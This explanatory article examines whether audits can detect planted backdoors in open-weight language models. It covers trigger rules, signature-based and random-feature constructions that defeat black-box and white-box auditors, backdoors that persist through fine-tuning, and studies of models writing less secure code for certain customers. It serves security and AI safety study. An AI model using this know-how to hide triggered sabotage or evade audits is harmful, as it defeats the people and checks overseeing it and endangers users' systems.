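# Undetectable Backdoors and the Limits of Testing: Can an Audit Find Sabotage in an Open-Weight Language Model?

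## What a planted backdoor is and what an auditor might try to do about it

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when a secret condition holds. Otherwise the model works as its users expect, so everyday use and routine testing are unlikely to expose the backdoor. Researchers have been building backdoors into image classifiers and language models for most of a decade, mostly to study defences. Governments now care too, because of open-weight models, whose numerical parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and inspect. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, much of this use is hard to track, and the models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss.

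Suppose a developer in one country releases a coding model worldwide. It writes sound code for hobbyists, banks and the people who run benchmarks. But when the files around a request show that the code is for one defence contractor, the model leaves out a check on the length of incoming messages, and anyone who knows about the omission can take over the finished program. The developer chose that condition and told nobody. A customer elsewhere could use the model for years and see only good code.

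That case is invented. The nearest published evidence concerns differences that may well be accidental. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on 50 coding tasks, repeating each task five times with each of 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no description and 27.2% of the time when the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet. In *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the defence consultancy Booz Allen reported that a vulnerability score for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the prompt mentioned a US government agency. The score rose less for two other Chinese models and did not rise for a fourth, Kimi K2.5.

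Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, ran a stricter test on a small version of Qwen3-Coder. Luria had the model write the same web service 190 times for each named customer, then ran automated attacks on every copy that ran. Copies for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than copies for a Chinese one. The gap disappeared after Luria's company, Hirundo, edited the weights to remove the model's political alignment. Hirundo offers such edits to customers, so it was testing its own product.

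The earlier findings, which Luria calls early evidence of backdoors, are backdoors in the sense used here only if somebody planted the behaviour on purpose, and none of the three studies shows that. Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write insecure code. It suggests instead that training for political conformity taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected its code. The findings are also unlike what a competent saboteur would build. Any suspicious tester would think of trying "Tibet" or "US government", and these terms shift the model's behaviour only on average. A saboteur could choose a trigger no tester would think of, and make the behaviour appear every time the trigger does.

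### Who does what, and with what access

The *saboteur* is the party that plants the backdoor, here often a state acting through a model developer. The *trigger* is the input, or feature of an input, that activates the backdoor, and the *payload* is what the model then does. In the invented case, the trigger is any sign of the contractor's project and the payload is the missing check. The payload may itself be what programmers call a backdoor, a hidden way into a piece of software, but from here on "backdoor" always means the one in the model. The *auditor* examines the model without knowing the trigger.

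A backdoored model must contain some rule that separates triggers from other inputs. This *trigger rule* is a function V that returns 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) calls it the verifier. The rule can be as simple as "the input contains this odd word", or it can respond to a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many words. A defender can defeat the simple rule by blocking one word, but a rich rule accepts an endless supply of triggers, so a saboteur who knows the rule can make a new trigger each time the defender blocks one.

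Sometimes the saboteur also holds a secret key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm returns an accurate classifier and keeps a key. With the key, the firm can work out how to change a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the sum requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. The firm can then sell this as a service. The paper formally defines a backdoor as two procedures. One produces the model and the key, and the other uses the key to turn an ordinary input x into a nearby input x′ on which the model gives the opposite answer.

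An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs and read outputs, like a customer of an online service. An auditor with *white-box access* also sees the architecture and every weight. Kaneko's version of white-box access adds the system prompts and configuration files needed to run the model, and assumes that the auditor knows everything about the saboteur's training procedure except the trigger rule. An open-weight release includes the weights and architecture, but seldom the training data or a full account of the training. Even with that access, a large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell what it will do just by reading them.

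### Five tasks that go under the name of "finding the backdoor"

People who argue about whether an audit can catch sabotage often mean different things by "catch". At least five tasks are in play.

| Task | What the auditor needs | What success yields |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the model has a backdoor | The model, and a notion of what a clean one would be like | A verdict on the model, without a trigger or a cure |
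| Finding one trigger | A way to search through inputs, and a way to recognise the payload | Hard evidence, and one input to block |
| Reconstructing the trigger rule | Examples that someone has already marked as trigger or non-trigger | A test that predicts which inputs will fire the backdoor |
| Flagging a trigger as it arrives in use | The model, and the particular input in question | A chance to refuse that input before it does harm |
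| Removing the backdoor without finding it | Knowledge of the task the model is meant to do, or trusted data | A model that is safer to use, whether or not anyone had sabotaged it |

Most people think of an audit as deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and the word *undetectable* refers to this task. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient auditor can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. This definition needs a *clean reference*, the backdoor-free model or range of models that the suspect model is supposed to resemble. In the loan example, the bank can easily supply one by naming the training method and asking what honest training with it would have produced. An outsider auditing a language model from a foreign laboratory has no clean version to compare it with.

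Finding a trigger is a different task from detecting a backdoor. A confirmed trigger proves that a backdoor exists, but an auditor may have good reason to think a model was sabotaged and still be unable to make it misbehave. A backdoor that resists attempts to trigger it is called *unelicitable*.

Reconstruction requires more than finding a single trigger. Kaneko regards it as the real goal of defence because a defender who blocks triggers one at a time will always be behind. Knowing the rule that determines which inputs are triggers would let the defender screen every incoming input.

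A more modest aim is to detect a trigger when it is used. The auditor then only has to judge whether the current input is setting off something abnormal, not assess the model as a whole. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* because earlier work had shown that judging a model without a particular input to examine can be impossible. They point out that detecting the trigger when it is used is enough if the saboteur gets only one chance to tamper with the model, as with weights that a user has already downloaded.

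Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for certain kinds of task, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none. The proof requires the true answers to the questions put to the model to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern. The defender can directly check anything it requires of the suspect model itself.

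Proving that one of these tasks is impossible does not prove that the others are. Digital signatures show why. A signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge it. Suppose a saboteur builds the trigger rule from such a scheme, so that the model misbehaves only on inputs with a valid signature. An auditor who can only send inputs will never produce a valid signature by chance, and so learns nothing about the backdoor. Now suppose the auditor also has the weights, and the routine that checks signatures is attached to the network as a separate, readable component. The auditor can then see that the model has a backdoor, and can run the routine on each new input to flag every trigger or cut the routine out. But finding a trigger is still as hard as forging a signature. Access to the weights therefore makes four of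 the tasks easy on this model but leaves one impossible.

Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defender can flag triggers as they are used if the saboteur may hide the rule inside an arbitrary scrambled program, so settling for this more modest task brings no general guarantee. Kaneko's result favours the defender, but Kaneko says it applies only to reconstruction.

### How the trigger rule gets into the model

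The *installation channel* is the route by which the trigger rule enters the model, and it strongly affects what can stay secret. Kaneko lists six such channels.

- **Labels of the training data.** In *poisoning*, the saboteur adds training examples that pair triggers with the payload, and ordinary training does the rest.
- **Specially crafted training inputs.** The saboteur tunes the example inputs themselves to the secret rule, so that they carry information that the labels alone would not.
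- **Training randomness.** Training starts from random numbers, and a saboteur can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data while drawing those numbers from a subtly rigged source.
- **Direct weight edits.** The saboteur writes the rule into the parameters, with no need for the model to learn it from examples.
- **A secret supplied in use.** A key arrives with the system prompt or some other part of the input each time the model runs.
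- **Outside code.** The model consults a program or remote service beyond its own weights, and that program decides whether the trigger is present.

The strongest proofs of undetectability are for backdoors planted through the randomness used in training, whereas most published attacks on language models poison the training data. We can't infer from this which method a state would choose.

### The theory in plain words

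The proofs in this field borrow their vocabulary from cryptography and from the theory of learning.

An algorithm is *efficient*, or runs in *polynomial time*, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer. The theorems assume that the auditor can use any efficient method, but no others. They show that the auditor's work becomes hopeless as the saboteur makes the secret longer, but someone still has to calculate how long the secret must be for a given model.

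Two sources of models are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a sample came from. Let h be a model from honest training, h̃ one from the saboteur's procedure, and A any efficient test that outputs 1 for "suspicious" and 0 otherwise. The requirement is that

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n, where n measures the length of the secret. The two sources may in truth be quite different, and an auditor with unlimited time might separate them at once. What the definition rules out is doing so in any feasible time. With black-box access, A may only query the model; with white-box access, A receives the whole description.

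A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers. A laptop can do this instantly, but recovering the primes from the product is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible if they are large enough. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, which covers the 2022 work, explains that any one-way function is enough to build digital signatures. Signature-based backdoors are therefore possible in principle if cryptography is possible at all.

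The qualifier "as far as anyone knows" is needed because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers start from a *hardness assumption*, the belief that no efficient algorithm solves some particular problem, and then prove that whoever could detect this backdoor could also solve that problem. Goldwasser and colleagues base one of their 2022 constructions on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers have attacked for decades without success. Much of modern encryption relies on similar assumptions, so it would be odd to reject the theorems because this one might be false, and there are better objections to them.

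The last idea is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a framework from learning theory for studying when an algorithm can learn a rule from labelled examples. The learner sees random inputs x, each with its correct label f(x). With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule h that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The learning is efficient if, for any distribution of inputs, the running time is polynomial in the size of the inputs, 1/ε and 1/δ. For an auditor, f is the trigger rule and the labels mark which inputs activated the backdoor.

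Suppose the auditor knows that one secret word out of 50,000 sets the model off. The obvious method is to pick any word that fits all the labelled examples so far. By a standard bound, (ln 50,000 + ln 100) / 0.01, or about 1,540 examples, are enough to be 99% sure of finding a rule that errs on at most 1% of inputs. But if only one input in a million contains the trigger, the rule "nothing is a trigger" also errs on fewer than 1% of inputs, even though it misses every trigger. Kaneko therefore counts errors on triggers and on harmless inputs separately. He assumes the auditor has labelled examples to learn from, and notes that in practice these come from adversarial testing or the study of past incidents. Some rules, which cryptographers value and a saboteur would want for a trigger, cannot be learned by any efficient learner, however many examples it sees.

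### The question in dispute

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a planted backdoor. If that holds for language models, no audit can clear a rival state's open-weight release, however skilled the auditors. But the theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a saboteur with the right channel, working on the right kind of model, can defeat every efficient auditor. The proof against white-box auditors covers networks with a single hidden layer, and Quanta Magazine described extending it to deep networks as the big open question. Training a deep network adjusts every weight, which may erase a pattern planted in the starting values. A state that wanted to sabotage a coding model would be working with billions of trained weights, and its backdoor would have to survive until it was needed and then work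 inside somebody else's systems. The two sides disagree about whether the worst-case theorems describe what such a saboteur would actually do.

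## Backdoors that no amount of querying can reveal

Most testing of language models consists of sending inputs and reading outputs, whether the inputs come from a benchmark or from a red team (people whose job is to make a model misbehave). Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a saboteur can take any classifier and add a backdoor that no efficient auditor will notice through such black-box testing, even by choosing each query based on all the earlier answers. The theorem covers every efficient testing procedure, including those that nobody has invented yet.

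### The formal definition

The definition starts with an honest training procedure, Train, which the bank in the loan example believes it is paying for. Train takes labelled examples from some distribution D and returns a classifier h, which assigns every input either 1 for "approve" or −1 for "refuse".

The two procedures that make up a backdoor are *Backdoor*, which draws on the same examples and returns a classifier h̃ with its secret key bk, and *Activate*, which uses the key to alter an input x into x′ such that

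‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The number γ limits how far x′ may stray from x, so that an altered loan application still looks like the same application.

The conditions so far ensure only that the key works. The backdoor must also be secret, which means that for every distribution D, the classifiers from Backdoor must be computationally indistinguishable from those from Train. A black-box auditor, whatever queries it makes, must have no more than a negligible advantage over guessing which procedure produced the classifier.

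Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so h̃ must be as accurate as h on ordinary data, and triggers must be vanishingly rare there. But h̃ can be a mediocre classifier if honest training would have produced one too. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker form of undetectability, for observers who see only average scores on the data. Someone who picks a model from a public leaderboard is in roughly that position.

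The definition assumes that the key holder can give the model an altered input. A loan applicant can do this easily, but a saboteur who wants a coding model to fail inside someone else's company may not be able to.

### From a password to a signature

The crudest backdoor works like a password. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that checks the least significant bits of its input for a fixed key and, if the key is there, outputs the answer specified by the neighbouring bits. Anyone who reads the model's code can find the key and use it on any input.

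Goldwasser and colleagues begin with something a little subtler, a checksum. The saboteur divides the numbers that make up an input into n groups and draws a secret string of n bits, v₁ to vₙ. In each group, the network counts how many of the numbers are zero or above. Call the group's parity 1 if that count is odd and 0 if it is even. The trigger rule is then

V(x) = 1 if the parity of group i equals vᵢ for every i from 1 to n, and V(x) = 0 otherwise.

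Suppose there are three groups and the secret string is 1, 0, 0. An input with parities 1, 1, 0 differs from the string only in the middle group, so flipping the sign of one number in that group turns the input into a trigger. A switch at the end of the network outputs the network's normal answer when V(x) = 0 and the saboteur's chosen answer when V(x) = 1.

If the secret is drawn at random, any given input passes each group with probability 1/2 and all n groups with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Yet the saboteur never has to change more than n numbers, plus one more whose sign determines the network's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an n of about 2,048, which makes the chance of an accidental trigger about one in 10⁶¹⁶.

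Even this simple device defeats an auditor who can only query. Until the auditor happens to query a trigger, every answer is the one the honest network would have given, so the auditor learns only that those inputs were not triggers. After q queries, the chance of having hit a trigger is at most q/2ⁿ, a bound that requires no hardness assumption.

The backdoor's secret can leak through the network itself or through its triggers. Anyone who can read the network can find the groups and the secret string, and then make triggers at will. Someone who knows the grouping can recover the whole string from a single trigger by computing its parities, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that an outsider with enough triggers can learn to use the backdoor.

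A digital signature scheme fixes this weakness by letting anyone check signatures without being able to make them. The scheme has three algorithms, called Gen, Sign and Verify. Gen creates two matching keys, sk, which the signer keeps secret, and vk, which is public. Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message m. Verify uses vk to accept or reject a signature. For the scheme to be secure, a forger who has vk and can request signatures on any messages it likes must have only a negligible chance of producing a new message and signature that Verify accepts. Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues devised the first scheme with a rigorous proof of security, which Quanta Magazine dates to 1988.

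The saboteur now puts Verify where the checksum was. The model treats each input as having three parts, x = (w, y, σ). Most of the content is in w, y is a single bit that encodes the answer the saboteur wants, and σ is a stretch of n bits where a signature might be. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts,

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The key bk is the signing key sk, which appears nowhere in the model. To trigger the backdoor, Activate sets y, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into the σ part of the input. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

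### The loan application at 128-bit security

Suppose the honest classifier would refuse a certain applicant. The firm that trained it leaves the name, age, income and address on the application unchanged and sets y to 0, since (−1)⁰ = 1 means "approve". It signs the result and writes the signature into details that no loan officer would scrutinize. When the bank runs the backdoored classifier, Verify accepts the signature and the classifier approves the loan. Without a valid signature, Verify rejects and the applicant gets the honest classifier's decision.

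The bank's chance of finding the backdoor by accident depends on the strength of the signature scheme. The US standards agency NIST expects that breaking a scheme with S bits of security takes roughly 2^S basic operations. At 128 bits, that is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the bank had made a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang, it would have made about 4 × 10²⁶, and its chance of having forged a signature would be about one in a trillion.

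The example ignores the length of signatures. One common scheme, Ed25519, produces 64-byte signatures, which hold as much information as 154 decimal digits, and no loan form has that many digits to spare. The theorem assumes that the input is longer than the signature, which is reasonable for a photograph or a long prompt. But even an image can be too small. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) reports fitting an Ed25519 signature into images of 32 by 32 pixels, but not the 2,420-byte signature of Dilithium2, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers.

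Text raises a further problem for the saboteur because a changed letter or word is visible, unlike a change to the last bit of a pixel. Kalavasis and colleagues extend undetectable backdoors to language models using steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text. They assume that the saboteur has a suitable hiding function and do not build one.

Where there is room, the backdoor works as the theorem predicts. Ngo and colleagues added it to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The clean model had an accuracy of 92.26% and the backdoored model 92.29%. When the images carried valid signatures, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 0.80%. On the larger ImageNet collection, its accuracy stayed at 80.11% without a valid signature and fell to 1.03% with one. A single wrong pixel was enough to stop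 the backdoor from activating, so an input that is cropped or compressed before it reaches the model may fail to trigger it.

### Finding any difference means forging a signature

The proof shows how to turn a successful auditor into a forger. Suppose an efficient auditor A could tell h̃ from h by querying, with advantage ε over guessing.

1. A would-be forger receives a verification key vk from a stranger and does not know the matching signing key.
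2. The forger trains an honest classifier h and builds h̃ around vk. This is possible because h̃ contains only the verification key.
3. The forger runs A, answers its queries from h̃, and checks each query for a valid signature as it goes by.
4. The two models answer alike until A sends an input with a valid signature, so A's advantage cannot exceed its chance of sending one. With probability at least ε, then, the forger sees a valid signature that the stranger never made.

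If ε were more than negligible, the forger would have broken the signature scheme. So ε is negligible, and A is guessing.

All of these steps still work if A can read the code. The forger could give A the full description of h̃, including vk, and an input on which h̃ and h disagreed would still be a forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore have a stronger result than black-box undetectability. Even with access to every weight, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

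The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the minimal cryptographic assumption, so an auditor has little to gain by doubting it.

The theorem assumes an auditor who sees only outputs. A real customer can also time the replies, which offers a little more hope of detection, but I don't expect it to help much. In the experiments of Ngo and colleagues, extracting and checking a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image. But this ratio fell as the classifier grew, and a large language model does far more computation per input than ResNet-18. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a network only four layers deep can check certain lattice-based signatures, so a saboteur could run the check beside a deeper network without adding a layer.

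### Seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones

Suppose the bank catches a fraud ring and seizes a hundred doctored applications. The bank could learn from these how to doctor any application if the ring used the checksum backdoor, but not if it used the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property of the signature backdoor *non-replicability*.

The definition compares an informed player and an uninformed player, who both have the backdoored model h̃. The informed player may also submit inputs of its choice to Activate and see the triggers it returns. Each player tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that get opposite answers from h̃, and the informed player may not submit a trigger it received from Activate. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient informed player, some efficient uninformed player succeeds with nearly the same probability, up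 to a negligible difference.

The definition requires only that seeing triggers does not make it easier to find new small changes to an input that flip the answer. It has to be comparative because ordinary classifiers have *adversarial examples*, which are changes of this kind that nobody planted. If the definition required that no one could ever find a new one, many models without a backdoor would fail it.

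The proof again relies on signatures being hard to forge. The uninformed player generates its own key pair, replaces the verification key in a copy of h̃ with its own, and runs the informed player on that copy. Because it holds the matching signing key, it can supply every trigger the informed player asks for. The flipped pair that the informed player outputs cannot depend on a new signature, because the informed player would have had to forge it. The pair must therefore exploit an ordinary flaw in the honest classifier, so it also works on the original h̃.

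In the loan case, each signature covers the rest of the application, so a customer who has bought one approval cannot copy the signature onto a friend's form. A state whose own banks and ministries use the sabotaged model would also want this protection, because without it a rival who intercepted a few triggers could turn the backdoor against them. The 2022 paper's other main construction, which auditors cannot detect even by reading the weights, lacks this protection because a single trigger reveals the key.

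### Further training can leave the backdoor untouched

A cautious customer might retrain the model a little, hoping to disrupt any hidden backdoor. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. If a small change to a weight would not affect the error, gradient descent leaves that weight unchanged.

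Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a saboteur can bring this about for every weight at once. Given any neural network N with d layers, they construct a network N′ with d + 1 layers that computes exactly the same function, and for which

∇ℓ(w) = 0

whatever error measure ℓ the customer chooses. Here w is the full list of weights and ∇ℓ(w) records how the error responds to each of them. Gradient descent on N′ therefore changes nothing, however long it runs.

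The construction puts three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Altering one weight can change the output of at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The final unit also tolerates some change. It adds up the three votes, each 0 or 1, and checks whether the total reaches 3/2. Since unaltered copies always agree, any threshold between 0 and 3 would give the same result.

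The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it covers only changes to one weight at a time, which is all a gradient measures. A customer who altered many weights together could still disrupt two of the copies. People would also soon notice that training had no effect on the network, since they download open-weight models partly to adapt them.

The signature backdoor persists through retraining less conspicuously, which would suit a saboteur better. The customer's ordinary training data contains no valid signatures, so the signature check always fails. If the last unit of the checking routine is of a common type that outputs zero for any negative input, small changes to the routine's weights do not change that output. Gradient descent then adapts the rest of the model and leaves the routine unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that most natural versions of their construction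 behave this way.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-pruning, a defence that deletes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean data. Fine-pruning could remove the backdoor routine, since a unit that never fires without a signature is an obvious candidate for deletion. The persistence theorem concerns gradient descent, so it doesn't guarantee that the routine would survive pruning.

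### The checking routine is there to be read

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of the signature construction, which is that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. They did not try to hide the routine from someone reading the weights. Michael Kim, who worked on the proof, told Quanta Magazine that the added code might simply read "If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different." Eggen and colleagues also judge that the routine would be easy to find through white-box inspection.

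This matters for open-weight models because a release is mostly a file of numbers, which standard software loads into a published architecture. A saboteur would have to ship a separate checking program as extra code, in plain view. To avoid that, the saboteur has to express the program as weights.

In principle, a signature check can always be built into a neural network, because a network can reproduce any logic circuit, layer for layer. The result may not look natural, however. Goldwasser and colleagues think their four-layer lattice version would look more like a trained network than an arbitrary signature check would, but they could not prove it. Another of the four researchers, Or Zamir, suggested to Quanta Magazine that a saboteur might one day scramble the whole program into unintelligible code. That would still look suspicious, but it would leave the saboteur some deniability.

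### Cryptography compiled into a transformer

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues studied the problem in language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, and its weights normally come from training. Draguns and colleagues instead compile the weights by translating a cryptographic function into transformer components that compute it. In Kaneko's classification, this backdoor is installed through direct weight edits, so the trigger rule doesn't have to be one that a model could learn from examples.

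They claim that no efficient auditor can elicit the backdoor, even with white-box access. Password storage shows how this can be possible. A careful website stores f(password) instead of the password itself, where f is a one-way function. At each login, it applies f to whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who steals the file learns f and the stored value but cannot work back to a password that is too long to guess. Similarly, a model could apply f to part of the prompt and compare the result with a value stored in its weights. An auditor could understand every step of that calculation and still not know which input triggers the backdoor.

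This removes one fault of the plain password backdoor, which is that anyone can read the key in the code. Anyone who saw a fixed password once could still reuse it, and the signature construction is designed to address that.

Being hard to elicit is a weaker property than being hard to detect. An auditor with an efficient way of finding triggers could also use it to tell whether a model had a backdoor, provided that honest models contain no inputs with the same effect. Under that condition, an undetectable backdoor is also unelicitable. The converse is false, because the signature construction uses a routine that is easy to see but infeasible to trigger. The compiled backdoor also falls short of full white-box undetectability, as Eggen and colleagues note, and Kaneko lists its claimed property as unelicitability.

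Unelicitability still rules out much of what an auditor could otherwise do. Trigger inversion, a large family of defences, searches for inputs that activate the backdoor, but this search is hopeless against a cryptographic trigger rule. The auditor also cannot demonstrate the payload to a regulator or a court by making the model misbehave. The remaining option is to reject a model because its weights contain machinery that a language model has no evident need for.

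Even that judgement can be disputed, because signature checks also have legitimate uses. Ngo and colleagues propose using them to prove who owns a network, to restrict good answers to authorised users, and to trace which customer leaked a copy. A developer whose model contained such a routine could say that it was a watermark. An auditor who could not trigger the routine would have to work out its purpose from the weights alone.

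## Backdoors that survive inspection of every weight

An auditor who can read the weights can spot a signature-checking routine. The other main construction in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues has no such routine. The saboteur runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The resulting model has the same architecture as an honestly trained one and no extra code, and no efficient test can distinguish its weights from honestly trained ones.

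The proof covers a narrow family of small networks. Since 2024, four groups have tried to extend it to deeper or more realistic networks. Each has had to compromise, most often by making unrealistic assumptions about what a clean model looks like.

### Hiding a key in random numbers

The construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method trains a network with one hidden layer, in which only the output layer learns anything. An input x is a list of d numbers. Each hidden unit, or feature, has a list g of d weights from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and a random offset b between 0 and 1. It computes

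φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Here ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product: multiply each entry of g by the matching entry of x and add up the results. With m features, the classifier is

h(x) = sgn(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x)),

where sgn gives 1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one. Training sets the output weights w₁ to w_m and never touches g or b.

The saboteur first draws a secret key bk, which is also a list of d numbers. Then, instead of drawing each g freely, the saboteur draws it so that ⟨g, bk⟩ lies very close to a half-integer such as 3.5 or −1.5. Write this as ⟨g, bk⟩ = j + ½ + β, where j is a whole number that varies from feature to feature and β is a tiny error. To activate the backdoor, the saboteur adds the key to the input:

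φ(x + bk) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2π⟨g, bk⟩)

= cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2πj + π + 2πβ)

≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)) = −φ(x).

A cosine repeats after every full turn, so adding 2πj doesn't change it, while adding the extra half turn, π, reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.10 for some feature, the feature outputs cos 36° = 0.81. If ⟨g, bk⟩ is 3.5, adding the key raises the total to 3.60, and the feature outputs cos 216° = −0.81.

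Every feature changes sign at once, so their weighted sum does too, whatever the trained output weights are. The saboteur therefore doesn't need to influence training. The flip could fail only where the sum is so close to zero that the small errors outweigh it, and the proof assumes no such inputs exist.

Most entries of the key can be zero. For example, with 10,000 input numbers, the construction allows a key that changes 100 of them and has a length of 20. An auditor looking for a trigger rule in the network will find no separate component to remove, because the same arithmetic handles every input.

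### Why the weights look honest

For an ordinary Gaussian draw g, ⟨g, bk⟩ is about as likely to land near 3.2 as near 3.5, but for the saboteur's draws it always lands near a half-integer. The saboteur's draws therefore form thin parallel layers along the direction of the key, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In every other direction, they look like ordinary Gaussian draws.

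Anyone who knows the key can see the layers. A feature in a model without the backdoor has about a 2% chance of landing within 0.01 of a half-integer, so the chance that ten all do is about one in 10¹⁷. Without the key, the auditor has to search a d-dimensional space and can't tell when a guess is close. Even a guess at a distance of 1 from the key blurs the layers enough that the weights look Gaussian.

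The formal version of this search is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a list of Gaussian numbers. Either every z is a random number between 0 and 1, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction, γ is a large scaling factor, e is a little noise and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver must say which. To connect this with the backdoor, keep only the pairs whose z is close to ½. In the second case, each remaining y has an inner product with γs that lies near a half-integer, just like the saboteur's weights. An efficient solver for CLWE would also yield an efficient way to find unusually short vectors in lattices, which is the task that this proof assumes to be infeasible.

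An auditor who could detect the backdoor could also solve CLWE. Suppose someone has a batch of weight lists and wants to know whether they are Gaussian or pancakes. They can use the batch as the hidden layer, do the rest of the training honestly and give the model to the auditor. The result is exactly an honest model if the lists are Gaussian and exactly a backdoored one if they are pancakes, so an auditor who can tell the models apart can also tell the lists apart. The argument still holds if the auditor has all the training data.

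A trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran the right algorithm on the right data, and the model could still have a backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply those numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that they can be trusted if at least one party is honest. These remedies suit a customer who is only renting computing power, but they help less when the trainer also designs the training, as the developer of an open-weight model does.

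### A well-hidden key with limited value

Since x′ = x + bk, anyone who has both the original input and the altered one can subtract to get the key, then use it on any other input. An auditor with one such pair could prove the sabotage from the inner products with the recovered key. The signature backdoor doesn't let an observer recover and reuse the key this way.

There is a more basic objection, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider who knows nothing about the key can fool this classifier with smaller changes than the key holder makes. A rough calculation shows why. For Gaussian weights, the average of cos(2π⟨g, u⟩) over all features, where u is a change of length r, is

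e^(−2π²r²).

At r = 1 this is about three in a billion, so a random change of length 1 makes the features almost unrelated to their old values. The classifier's answer then flips about half the time, so an outsider needs to try only a few such changes to flip it. The key is at least 2 long, and 20 long in the example above.

Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their key was far smaller than the changes needed to fool a classifier without a backdoor, which they put at around √d. That may hold for classifiers in general, but cosine features react to much smaller changes. The theorem about concealment still holds, but the backdoor's remaining advantage is modest. It gives the key holder one fixed change that works on nearly every input.

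### The ReLU version and its weaker guarantee

Most modern networks use units more like the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. Each unit computes max(0, ⟨g, x⟩) with random Gaussian weights g, and the network outputs "approve" if the units' average exceeds a threshold.

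The saboteur now draws g from a Gaussian with a little extra variance, θ, along a secret direction ν that has few nonzero entries:

g ~ N(0, I + θνν^T), instead of g ~ N(0, I).

To activate the backdoor, the saboteur adds λν to the input, where λ sets the size of the change. This spreads out the values of ⟨g, x⟩, and since a ReLU replaces negative values with zero, a wider spread raises its average output. If the values have standard deviation σ, the average output is σ/√(2π). For an input of length 1 with no component along ν, with θ = 1 and λ = 2, the standard deviation rises from 1 to √(1 + 4 × 2) = 3, and the average output rises from 0.40 to 1.20. If the threshold lies between these two averages, the answer changes to "approve", but the backdoor can't turn an approval into a refusal.

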